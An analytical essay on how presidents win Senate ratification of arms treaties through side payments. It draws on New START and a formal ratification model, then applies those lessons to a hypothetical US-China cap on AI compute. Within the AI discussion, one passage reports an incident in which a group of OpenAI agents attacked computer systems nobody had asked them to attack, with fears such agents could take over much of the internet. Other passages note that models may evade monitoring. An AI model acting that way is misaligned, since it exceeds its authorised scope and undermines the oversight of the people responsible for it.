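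New START received more votes against it than any other treaty on the list that passed. Republicans had largely supported two earlier treaties under Democratic presidents, with three-quarters voting for Kennedy's test ban and four-fifths for Johnson's Non-Proliferation Treaty. On this list, the Senate divided sharply only in 1999 and 2010, and between those votes it unanimously approved a Republican president's treaty. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* argues that the opposition to New START was not unique. The 1999 vote supports this, although three votes are too few to establish a trend.

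### How much the cases can prove

Presidents of both parties commonly made side payments, but these did not guarantee success. Of the five agreements that came with payments, three passed, including New START, and two failed. That record does not show that payments are useless, because presidents have less reason to offer them when they expect an easy vote, so the agreements that came with payments were probably harder to pass to begin with.

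None of these cases involves a president who offered skeptics no concessions and failed to win ratification. Such a case would help to show what happens when skeptics get nothing. The Moscow Treaty shows that concessions are not always necessary, but Bush differed from Carter, Clinton and Obama in his party, his reputation and the state of relations with Russia, so the treaty cannot show which of these differences made concessions unnecessary.

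Presidents also made concessions to different people. In 1963, 1972 and 1999 the Joint Chiefs or the laboratories set the main conditions, and presidents hoped that senators would follow their advice. In 1979 and 2010 the military's support was not enough, and senators made their own demands. A president appoints the Chiefs and can usually satisfy them before he signs a treaty, but senators, whom he does not choose, can demand more after he signs, when he has the most to lose from failure.

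A list of signed treaties also leaves out the agreements that presidents abandoned because of domestic opposition. Kennedy's complete test ban in 1963 and a ban on multiple warheads in 1972 are two possible examples. In 1976, Ford set aside a nearly finished SALT II while Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination, a decision Ford later regretted. Skeptics may have demanded the most for treaties that were never signed, or a president may have guessed at their demands and never asked. The signed treaties therefore probably make domestic opposition look easier to overcome than it was.

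## Why do some presidents pay more than others for ratification?

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue that a president pays more for ratification when senators suspect he would want an arms treaty even if the other country were going to cheat. They treat the extra payment as what he must give to convince skeptics that the treaty is safe. Survey experiments support their premise that Americans are more willing to trust a hawk who makes peace than a dove who does. Their model fits the events of 2010 less well, because Senator Kyl won concessions and then voted against the treaty.

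### Two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, describes a head of government who negotiates abroad as playing at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, party figures and interest groups at home. Putnam called the bargaining between governments Level I and the decision at home to accept or reject the result Level II. A country's "win-set" contains every agreement that would win approval at home, so two governments can conclude only an agreement that lies in both win-sets.

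A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can help a negotiator refuse a demand, because he can say that his legislature would never accept it. During the Panama Canal negotiations in the 1970s, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Putnam thought the two-thirds rule strengthened American negotiators in this way, but also made other governments warier of dealing with them.

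After signing a treaty, a president can no longer improve its terms but can still win votes with side payments. The Carter White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other inducements to get the Panama Canal treaty through the Senate. Putnam argues that such payments are valuable only insofar as they improve the chance of ratification, so they should go to undecided people. By that standard, money meant to satisfy Kyl was poorly spent unless his opinion could sway other senators.

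Putnam also suggests that a leader who is popular at home can win approval more easily, even from people who do not understand the agreement. Lower popularity may have hurt Obama after his party's losses in the 2010 elections, but popularity does not explain why a president's views on arms control should affect the price of ratification. Kreps and colleagues explain that effect by looking at what most senators do not know.

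### What the players want

Their model has three American players. The president signs the treaty. The pivotal legislator casts the vote that decides ratification, which is the 67th in a full Senate. The endorser is another legislator, an expert whose opinion colleagues follow.

Before the game begins, chance settles whether the "state of the world" is good or bad. In a good state, the foreign country will carry out its cuts. In a bad one, it will sign the treaty and keep its weapons. The president and the endorser know which is true, but the pivotal legislator does not. The game then has three steps:

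1. The president proposes a treaty in which both countries reduce their military effort, and the foreign country accepts if the American cut is large enough.
2. The endorser decides whether to support it.
3. The pivotal legislator sees what the endorser has done and votes.

Each American player judges an outcome by the same formula:

U = (1 − m_D) + g · m_D / (m_D + m_F)

- **U** is how good the outcome is for that player.
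- **m_D** is domestic military effort, the share of its resources that the player's own country spends on its military.
- **m_F** is the foreign country's military effort.
- **g** is how much the player values success against the foreign country compared with consumption at home. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

The first part of the formula, 1 − m_D, is what the country has left to consume. The fraction is its share of the two countries' combined military effort, which determines how much it gets of whatever they are competing for.

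Each additional unit of military effort reduces consumption by the same amount but increases the country's share by less than the unit before. A player's ideal effort is the point where the gain from a little more effort equals the consumption given up. This occurs when g · m_F / (m_D + m_F)² = 1, so the ideal effort is m_D = √(g · m_F) − m_F.

Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose the foreign country's effort is 0.09.

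| Player | g | Ideal effort |
|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.64 | √0.0576 − 0.09 = 0.15 |
| Pivotal legislator | 1.00 | √0.09 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| Hawkish endorser | 1.44 | √0.1296 − 0.09 = 0.27 |

Suppose also that the United States is spending 0.21. The pivotal legislator is content with that, and the endorser would like to spend more. The president would like to cut to 0.15 even if the foreign country cut nothing.

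Legislators distrust a treaty that gives the president cover for an arms cut he wants anyway, because his signature is no evidence that the other side will comply. If they always approved such treaties, he would have reason to bring them unsafe ones too, so they have to reject some of his treaties, including some good ones.

A moderately hawkish president does not have this problem. He would accept the cut only if the foreign country were going to make its own, so the legislator can infer from his willingness to sign that the other side will cut too. He does not need an endorser to win ratification, so he does not have to pay one. An extreme hawk does not have the problem either, but only because he would refuse any cut large enough to satisfy the foreign country.

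### Why a bought endorsement still means something

A dovish president can ask a legislator who specializes in defense to vouch for the treaty. But these specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, and a hawkish specialist may dislike even a safe treaty. The president can offer the specialist something in return for an endorsement, though that might seem to give other legislators a reason to ignore it.

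Kreps and colleagues argue that they should not, because the expert knows whether the treaty is safe. An unsafe treaty would hurt him more, so he would charge more to support it.

The same invented players can illustrate this. Suppose the foreign country will sign only if the United States cuts its effort from 0.21 to 0.15. In return, it promises to cut its own from 0.09 to 0.08. The table gives each player's gain or loss compared with no treaty.

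| Player | Foreign country complies | Foreign country cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | +0.029 | +0.012 |
| Pivotal legislator | +0.012 | −0.015 |
| Hawkish endorser | −0.009 | −0.048 |

The president gains from the treaty whether or not the foreign country complies, while the legislator wants it only if the country complies. The endorser loses in both cases, but would accept 0.009 to support a safe treaty and would need 0.048 to support an unsafe one.

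If the legislator sees the endorser accept 0.02 to back the treaty, he can conclude that the treaty is safe, because the endorser would have rejected that offer for an unsafe one. If the endorser received 0.05, his support would not show that the treaty is safe. The legislator can therefore learn from the endorsement only if he can see the payment and knows roughly what the endorser's support should cost.

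In this example, the endorser, who already knows that the treaty is safe, costs the president only 0.009. Paying the pivotal legislator instead would cost more than 0.012. The legislator cannot tell a safe treaty from an unsafe one, so the president would have to offer more than any president with an unsafe treaty would be willing to pay.

The model does not specify what the payment is. Kreps and colleagues expect it to be military spending on something the treaty does not limit, because an expert who accepted a bridge for his home state would find it hard to claim he was defending national security. Public works, which Carter offered to win support for the Panama Canal treaties, would therefore have been a poor choice for an arms treaty. The model also implies, oddly, that a very dovish president may sign a treaty with deeper cuts than a moderate dove would and still end up with a larger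 total military effort.

### What raises the price

Changing one thing at a time in the example shows how the price of endorsing a safe treaty can rise.

| Change | Endorser's price |
|---|---|
| None | 0.009 |
| The United States cuts to 0.14 instead of 0.15 | 0.022 |
| The endorser is more hawkish, with a g of 1.69 | 0.021 |
| The endorser gains 0.03 politically if the treaty fails | 0.039 |

In the last case, the endorser wants more than the 0.029 the president would gain, so the president is better off not paying. He may then propose smaller cuts, if the foreign country will accept them, or risk a vote without the endorsement.

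A more dovish president also pays more, because he wants deeper cuts. The endorser would charge any president the same price for a given treaty, since that price depends only on the endorser's own losses. Kreps and colleagues show in their mathematical supplement that the president's best package contains the cuts that someone halfway between him and the endorser in hawkishness would choose. As he becomes more dovish, that halfway point moves with him, and both the cuts and the payment grow.

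Polarization makes ratification harder for Democratic presidents because it moves them further from the pivotal senator and gives Republicans more to gain from their defeats. As a result, more presidents need an endorser, endorsers demand more in return, and the treaties the Senate will approve contain smaller cuts.

If senators demand too much, a president may avoid the Senate altogether. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *No, Trump can’t count on a hawk’s advantage in making peace*, give Obama's nuclear deal with Iran as an example. He did not submit it for ratification, so he avoided making concessions to Republicans, but the deal lacked their support and Trump withdrew from it. A ratification premium may therefore help protect a treaty from the next president, but only if the senators who accept it continue to defend the treaty.

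### Kyl and the model

Much of what happened in 2010 fits the model. Obama sought support from a hawkish expert, Jon Kyl, and offered spending that the treaty did not restrict. Lamar Alexander said that Republicans listened to Kyl on nuclear weapons because Kyl had made them "a passion of his".

Senators' doubts about Obama also fit the model. Jeff Sessions argued that a president who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons was unlikely to be an effective negotiator. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in Obama's White House, told Kreps that George W. Bush could have asked legislators to trust him, but that they "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could".

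But these complaints differ slightly from the one in the model. Sessions and McFaul were talking about a president who might settle for too little, whereas in the model the foreign country's concession is fixed and the only uncertainty is whether it will keep its word.

Kyl's case is harder to explain. Kreps and colleagues write that he withdrew his support in November 2010, although he had never publicly promised it. Obama kept the spending package and turned to Bob Corker, who, like Kyl, was more conservative than the pivotal senator. Kyl then voted against the treaty without losing the money he had bargained for.

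This could not happen in the model, where the treaty and the payment either both take effect or both fail. In the example above, an endorser who accepts 0.02 and gets the treaty is 0.011 better off. If he can keep the 0.02 while the treaty fails, he is 0.02 better off, so he has no reason to endorse it. Kyl was close to that position, because Obama had already announced the spending, wanted much of it himself, and would have to ask Congress for it every year whatever the Senate did with the treaty.

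Gates and Lugar tried to link the money to the treaty by warning that modernization would be in danger if the treaty failed. If senators had fully believed them, the money would have depended on the treaty, as it does in the model. But the warning did not tie the money to Kyl's own vote. As long as enough other Republicans voted yes, he could oppose the treaty and still expect the money.

Ratification also did not guarantee the promised funding. The model does not account for a president who gets his treaty and then requests less than he promised, as Obama did from 2013 to 2015. An endorser who expected this would demand more at the start or want the money before he voted.

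Kyl's refusal should also have counted against the treaty. When legislators have only one potential endorser and he refuses, they cannot tell whether the treaty is unsafe or he is hard to please. In 2010, senators could consult many other experts, most of whom supported the treaty without making demands as specific as Kyl's. Their advice probably did more to reassure undecided senators than the size of the spending plan did, because nobody knew how much spending should have been enough to win over Kyl or Corker.

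The size of the modernization plan is a poor measure of the premium, which is the difference between what Obama paid and what a more hawkish president would have paid for the same treaty. That difference cannot be observed directly because no such president submitted New START. Either president might have requested much of the $85 billion anyway, so the premium may have been little more than the $5 billion or $6 billion added in November.

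The treaty's cuts were too modest to explain a high price, so within the model the explanation has to be Kyl's hawkishness or his party's wish to defeat Obama. Kreps and colleagues admit that the two are almost impossible to tell apart, because a very hawkish senator and a very partisan one would behave the same way. This makes the model hard to prove wrong. It also leaves open whether Obama paid more because he was seen as a dove or simply because he was a Democrat.

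Finally, the foreign country in the model does not react to what the president offers senators. This is realistic for the spending, since Kreps and colleagues found no sign that Moscow objected to the money Carter and Obama offered during their ratification debates. It is less realistic for the assurances on missile defense, because Russia's parliament responded to them with a law of its own.

Obama might also have paid less at home if Russia had taken a more active part in the bargaining. He could have told Russia that the Senate would reject a weak treaty and asked for better terms. Kreps and colleagues doubt that this would have replaced the side payments, because an endorser cannot commit in advance to supporting a treaty. Even if Russia had given Kyl everything he wanted, Kyl could have asked for more once Obama had signed.

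### Does it take a Nixon?

Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism when he went to China in 1972 to improve relations with its communist government. People have said ever since that only Nixon could have done it, because nobody could accuse him of being soft on communism. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) call the evidence for this claim mixed, partly because real hawks and doves face different situations, so they tested it with hypothetical presidents.

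Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe a survey from April and May 2017 in which 1,200 Americans read about a president in 2027 who faced a tense rivalry with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the participants read that he had withdrawn troops and canceled military exercises, and the rest read that he had changed nothing. They then said whether they approved of how he was doing his job.

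| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in disapproval after the peaceful gesture | 12 points | 35 points |
| If China took advantage of it | Penalty | Larger penalty |
| If China responded in a friendly way | Reward | Penalty |

Both kinds of president lost some support when they made the gesture, but the dove lost 23 points more. He lost support even when his gesture worked. Participants were more confident that peace was in the national interest when a hawk proposed it, which is the reasoning in the ratification model. They also thought that a hawk who made peace was a moderate, a separate advantage that doesn't depend on what he knows.

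The experiment is good evidence about public opinion but only indirect evidence about treaties. The hypothetical president gave something up without asking China for anything in return, so participants had no terms or inspections to judge. They were also ordinary citizens, and most Americans paid little attention to New START. In a December 2010 Pew survey, 83 percent said they had heard a little or nothing about it. Senators may have worried about how voters would react later, but few voters were weighing Obama's reputation against the treaty at the time.

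The hawk's advantage may also be limited to democracies. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that it depends on elections. Voters know less about foreign affairs than their leader does, so they use his reputation to judge his decisions. An autocrat does not need to convince voters, and the officials who can remove him often know as much as he does. Goldfien therefore expects doves to be the better peacemakers in autocracies. In the two cases he examines, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel, an elected hawk made peace with an unelected dove: Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Menachem Begin with Anwar Sadat. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they do show that an elected hawk may need a dovish counterpart to make peace.

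Goldfien also cites research suggesting that foreign publics prefer to deal with doves. In a 2021 experiment, about 2,200 Americans read about a Russian leader who was closing either one or five of his seven Arctic bases. Among those who read that he was closing one, about 30 percent wanted the United States to close bases in return when he had a reputation as a hawk. The figure was 16 points higher when he had a reputation as a dove. In a companion experiment where Russia was the stronger power in the Arctic, the leader's reputation made almost no difference when he closed only one base, because few people wanted to close American bases at all.

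A country that wants a treaty approved without giving senators much in return would therefore like a hawkish president, but a hawk may never negotiate one, because he is less willing to make concessions and the other side may be less willing to believe him. Nixon was flexible enough to accept Beijing's position that Taiwan and the mainland were one China. In May 2018, when Trump was preparing to meet the leader of North Korea, Kreps and colleagues doubted that he was moderate enough to make a similar concession.

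## What would a reduction in AI compute involve, and who would resist it at home?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Governments could agree to cap the compute used in a single training run, or the number of AI chips that a company or country holds. As of December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to neither. An American president who wanted such an agreement would face companies that have committed more than $3 trillion to building AI, officials who fear losing to China, and critics who doubt that inspectors could catch cheating or that AI is dangerous enough to justify a cap. The public is more sympathetic to restraint.

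### What governments could cap

A company trains a large model by running thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A cap on training runs limits the total number of operations, while a cap on chips limits how much computing a company can do in a given time, including inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

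Some laws already set thresholds for training compute, including the European Union's AI Act, at 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI, at 10²⁶. Developers who pass these thresholds take on extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan, but neither law limits how large a model they can train.

Governments could deepen a reduction by lowering the ceiling on training runs in steps or by taking chips out of use. Unlike New START's limit of 1,550 warheads, the ceiling might have to fall just to stop models from improving, because better algorithms get more from the same compute. If algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took eight times as much. Governments would have to cut the ceiling to an eighth of its original level to keep models where they were. *Keep the Future Human* (2023)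 proposes an international agency that could lower the limit for this reason.

A government could reduce AI compute by destroying chips, storing them or restricting them to inference. It could bring stored chips back into use if an agreement collapsed, much as it could reload warheads kept in storage under the Moscow Treaty.

### What governments have agreed so far

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the technology, while China called them an AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share testing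 methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). These agreements do not limit compute. The United States tries to limit China's compute by restricting sales of advanced chips, and it tightened those restrictions just before the meeting.

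On 29 September six American companies, including OpenAI, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, joined a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, but audits and board oversight would not reduce compute even if the law required them.

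### A draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, likely to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these rules:

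| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable working rate, together they would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. Someone with one small cluster would therefore struggle to train a prohibited model in secret. A government might try to link many small clusters, so the coalition would also have to find existing chips and track new ones as factories make them.

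These limits are far below current practice. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so companies could no longer train models as large as some they had already released. They could keep using existing models. The draft restricts training much more than it restricts chips, most of which could stay in service under inspection.

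The proposal also restricts research into better algorithms, which could make the cap ineffective. This restriction is probably the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips and measure a building's electricity use, but they would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find out what researchers were working on.

Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, require the United States to give up its lead in AI, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

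*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a simpler option for the United States alone, a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Companies could keep all their chips running and still earn money from their existing models.

### Limits on capability

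Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November 2026. They want leading AI companies to agree on how far AI may surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards work before they pass each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But their limits could loosen as safety methods improved, whereas a compute reduction would lower its ceiling.

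OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested basing common limits partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures its errors. A lower loss usually means a more capable model.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, gives the details:

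- **Loss misses later training.** After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a lower score as well, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
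- **Companies could cheat.** They could change their training so that the loss looked worse and the model was just as capable.
- **The limit could make AI less safe.** Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think the measure is easy to cheat. They point out that a company could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter "z", and that such a model would predict ordinary text badly. They still think the limit would be better than nothing.

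A compute cap has nearly the opposite strengths of a cap on loss. It can cover reinforcement learning, which runs on the same chips, but it misses better algorithms, which would show up in the loss. It is also easier to check from outside, because a foreign inspector can look for a data center but would need to trust a company, or have extensive access to it, to learn a model's loss. That advantage is probably decisive for an agreement between rival governments.

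Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. His chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow down without stopping. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "pacing" did not mean halting model training. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal "speed limits" to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The companies now asking for restraint are therefore not asking for the reduction that Scher and colleagues want.

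### Companies and their investors

A cap on AI compute would restrict private companies while they are investing enormous sums. New START limited weapons that belonged to the government, and no American company lost business because of it. The contractors who built those weapons stood to gain from the modernization funding.

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The figure includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. A company would still owe rent on a data center that a cap had left half empty. If the cap still let it use its chips for inference, it might keep most of its customers. A limit on the number of chips would hurt it more, and would hurt Nvidia most directly.

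Investors have reason to resist too, because they have paid for growth. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion. He agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A company in the lead might welcome a freeze that kept its rivals behind, so one company's support does not mean the industry would accept a cap.

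The industry has also spent heavily on politics. Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying in 2025 on all subjects, including AI. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to support candidates who favor light national rules for AI over stricter state laws. Brockman has since endorsed OpenAI's call for limits. The two positions are compatible if he wants companies to set the limits themselves, but they suggest he might oppose a cap set by Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more regulation.

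The industry can still lose despite all this money. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Large technology companies had wanted such a measure, and the House had passed its version of the bill, which included a ban, by 215 votes to 214. But the House was voting on the whole bill, and many senators were defending state powers or child-protection laws, so neither vote shows how many legislators would support a limit on compute.

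### China, verification and doubts about the danger

Obama wanted New START in 2010 and had to persuade skeptical senators, but Trump is himself skeptical of limits on AI. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology. He also backed building more data centers when he announced the companies' accord in September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). As long as he holds these views, a compute agreement is unlikely to reach the Senate.

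Fear of losing to China is a more common reason to object than indifference to the danger. Bessent wants to reduce the risks with China while continuing to compete. Even Amodei, who is much more worried than Trump, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and wants to keep restricting chip exports. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. This is a good argument against a unilateral cap, but a weaker one against an agreement that also binds China, provided the United States could tell whether China was complying.

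Saxby Chambliss and Mark Kirk voted against New START partly because they doubted its inspections, and verification would matter at least as much for a cap on AI compute. Scher and colleagues want to build controls into chips that would show whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. Until such controls work, inspectors would need continuous access to the chips. Russian inspectors visited American missile bases, but they were not stationed inside private companies with trade secrets worth billions of dollars. A senator who supported a cap in principle could still reject that level of access.

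Some opponents think the danger is too small or too uncertain to justify reducing AI compute. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is a large minority given how bad the outcome would be, but most of the researchers put the chance below 10 percent.

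Models have become much more capable since 2023, and the argument no longer rests only on predictions. Amodei based his September appeal partly on an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Skeptics can reply that the incident did little damage, as he acknowledged.

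### Public support for restraint

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an October 2026 AP-NORC poll. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, many of them researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that voters sided against the data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. A town that rejects a data center limits compute slightly, although the company can build elsewhere.

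These results are weak evidence of support for an international cap. Opponents of the data centers complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, and a developer might satisfy some of them by paying for a power plant. The answer "too fast" also doesn't show what respondents would give up to slow AI down, or whether they would accept a limit if they thought China might cheat.

AI gets much more public attention than New START did. Few Americans followed that treaty closely, so senators could bargain over it with little scrutiny from voters. Senators might have to justify to their constituents either opposing an AI agreement or voting to close a data center that employed local people.

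### Treaty, statute or executive agreement

A president could make a compute agreement in several ways, each with its own hurdle.

| Route | Approval needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | 34 senators can block it |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each chamber and the president's signature | Opponents in the Senate can usually prevent a vote unless 60 senators agree to end debate |
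| Executive agreement | The president alone | He may lack the power to enforce it on companies, and a successor can abandon it |
| Statute without an agreement | The same as for an agreement approved by Congress | It does not bind China |

Nixon used the second route for the SALT I Interim Agreement in 1972. Using it for a compute cap would reduce the number of Senate votes needed from 67 to 60 but would also require House approval.

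The House would probably get a vote anyway, because a president can carry out a missile treaty by giving orders to the armed forces but needs a law to punish a company for training a model that is too large. Passing such a law can take a long time. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also restricts private industry, in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law applying it to American companies until October 1998.

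An executive agreement would be the quickest option but the least secure. In 2023 Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. An agreement that covered military computing might also need congressional approval, because a 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment to limit American armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Lawyers could argue over whether the Pentagon's AI chips are armaments.

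Senators would probably also object to an agency that could lower the ceiling without asking them. In 2010 they insisted that New START's commission could not agree to new limits on missile defense without their consent. If they demanded the same for compute, supporters would need to win another vote each time better algorithms made a lower ceiling necessary.

The companies could instead agree on limits among themselves, as Altman and Brockman suggest. That needs no vote in Congress, but Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between competitors are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Chinese companies would also have to join, or the limits would not address the fear of losing to China.

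### Resistance inside China

Much less is known about who would oppose a cap in China, where companies and officials rarely fight over such questions in public. Xi has called for cooperation on safety and for keeping AI under human control. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. A warning in that journal makes it easier for officials to support limits, but it does not commit China to accepting inspectors or giving up chips.

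The two countries could also disagree over the terms. If each had to keep to the number of chips it already held, China would accept the disadvantage that American export restrictions were designed to create. If both had the same limit, the United States would have to give up more. Henry Jackson objected to unequal numbers of missile launchers in 1972, and officials in Beijing could make the same complaint about chips.

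## Would deeper AI compute reductions need side payments to domestic skeptics?

An American president who needed Congress to approve deep reductions in AI compute would probably have to offer skeptics something. Research money would be the nearest equivalent of the modernization funding Obama offered in 2010, but it would be risky because it could make AI more efficient and cancel out the reduction. Chip owners would care more about compensation, or about keeping the right to use their chips. Senators who distrust China would want tighter export controls, which China would resist. A hawkish president, or one acting after a frightening accident, could offer less.

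No published work on AI agreements seems to have examined the New START funding bargain. Any lesson for AI is therefore an analogy that rests mostly on one treaty fight.

### What people have proposed so far

The closest work is about inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, studied how countries checked compliance with nuclear agreements, including New START, and concluded that, with enough preparation, checking an AI agreement would be no harder than problems governments had already managed. He noted some domestic pressures on negotiators, such as the wish to protect commercial secrets and avoid new legislation, but did not study other obstacles to a treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) also draws lessons about inspections from agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements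 to Limit Frontier AI*, compared earlier treaties, including START, to see how countries leave them.

Most proposed side payments would go to other countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews ways to attract signatories, such as joint research and shared benefits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the country behind in AI could offer concessions to the one ahead.

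A simplified version of that argument, with invented numbers, also helps explain domestic skeptics. Suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to the leading country, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it is worth 0. The race could end in a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, but if it doesn't, the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning.

| Chance of disaster | Value of racing | Extra payment needed |
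|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96 | None |
| 10% | 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 0% | 1.0 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.20 | 0.20 |

Two senators can agree about everything except the danger, and one will support the agreement for nothing while the other wants a large payment.

A few people have suggested domestic payments. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, argues that AI would produce "a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone", including people who want to speed up AI. Americans would receive a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035.

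That offer would appeal most to people who already believe the forecast. An investor who expects ordinary growth has no reason to give up profits now for a share of a fortune he does not think will exist. The money also depends on AI continuing to improve under supervision, so a president who wanted to stop AI from improving could not promise that money.

Some advocates of dismantling the AI chip industry want governments to take the more conventional approach of buying out the companies and paying people who hand over chips.

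### Why the price could be high

In the ratification model of Kreps and colleagues, deeper arms cuts require larger side payments. If Congress also had to approve each later reduction in a compute ceiling, skeptics could demand a new payment each time.

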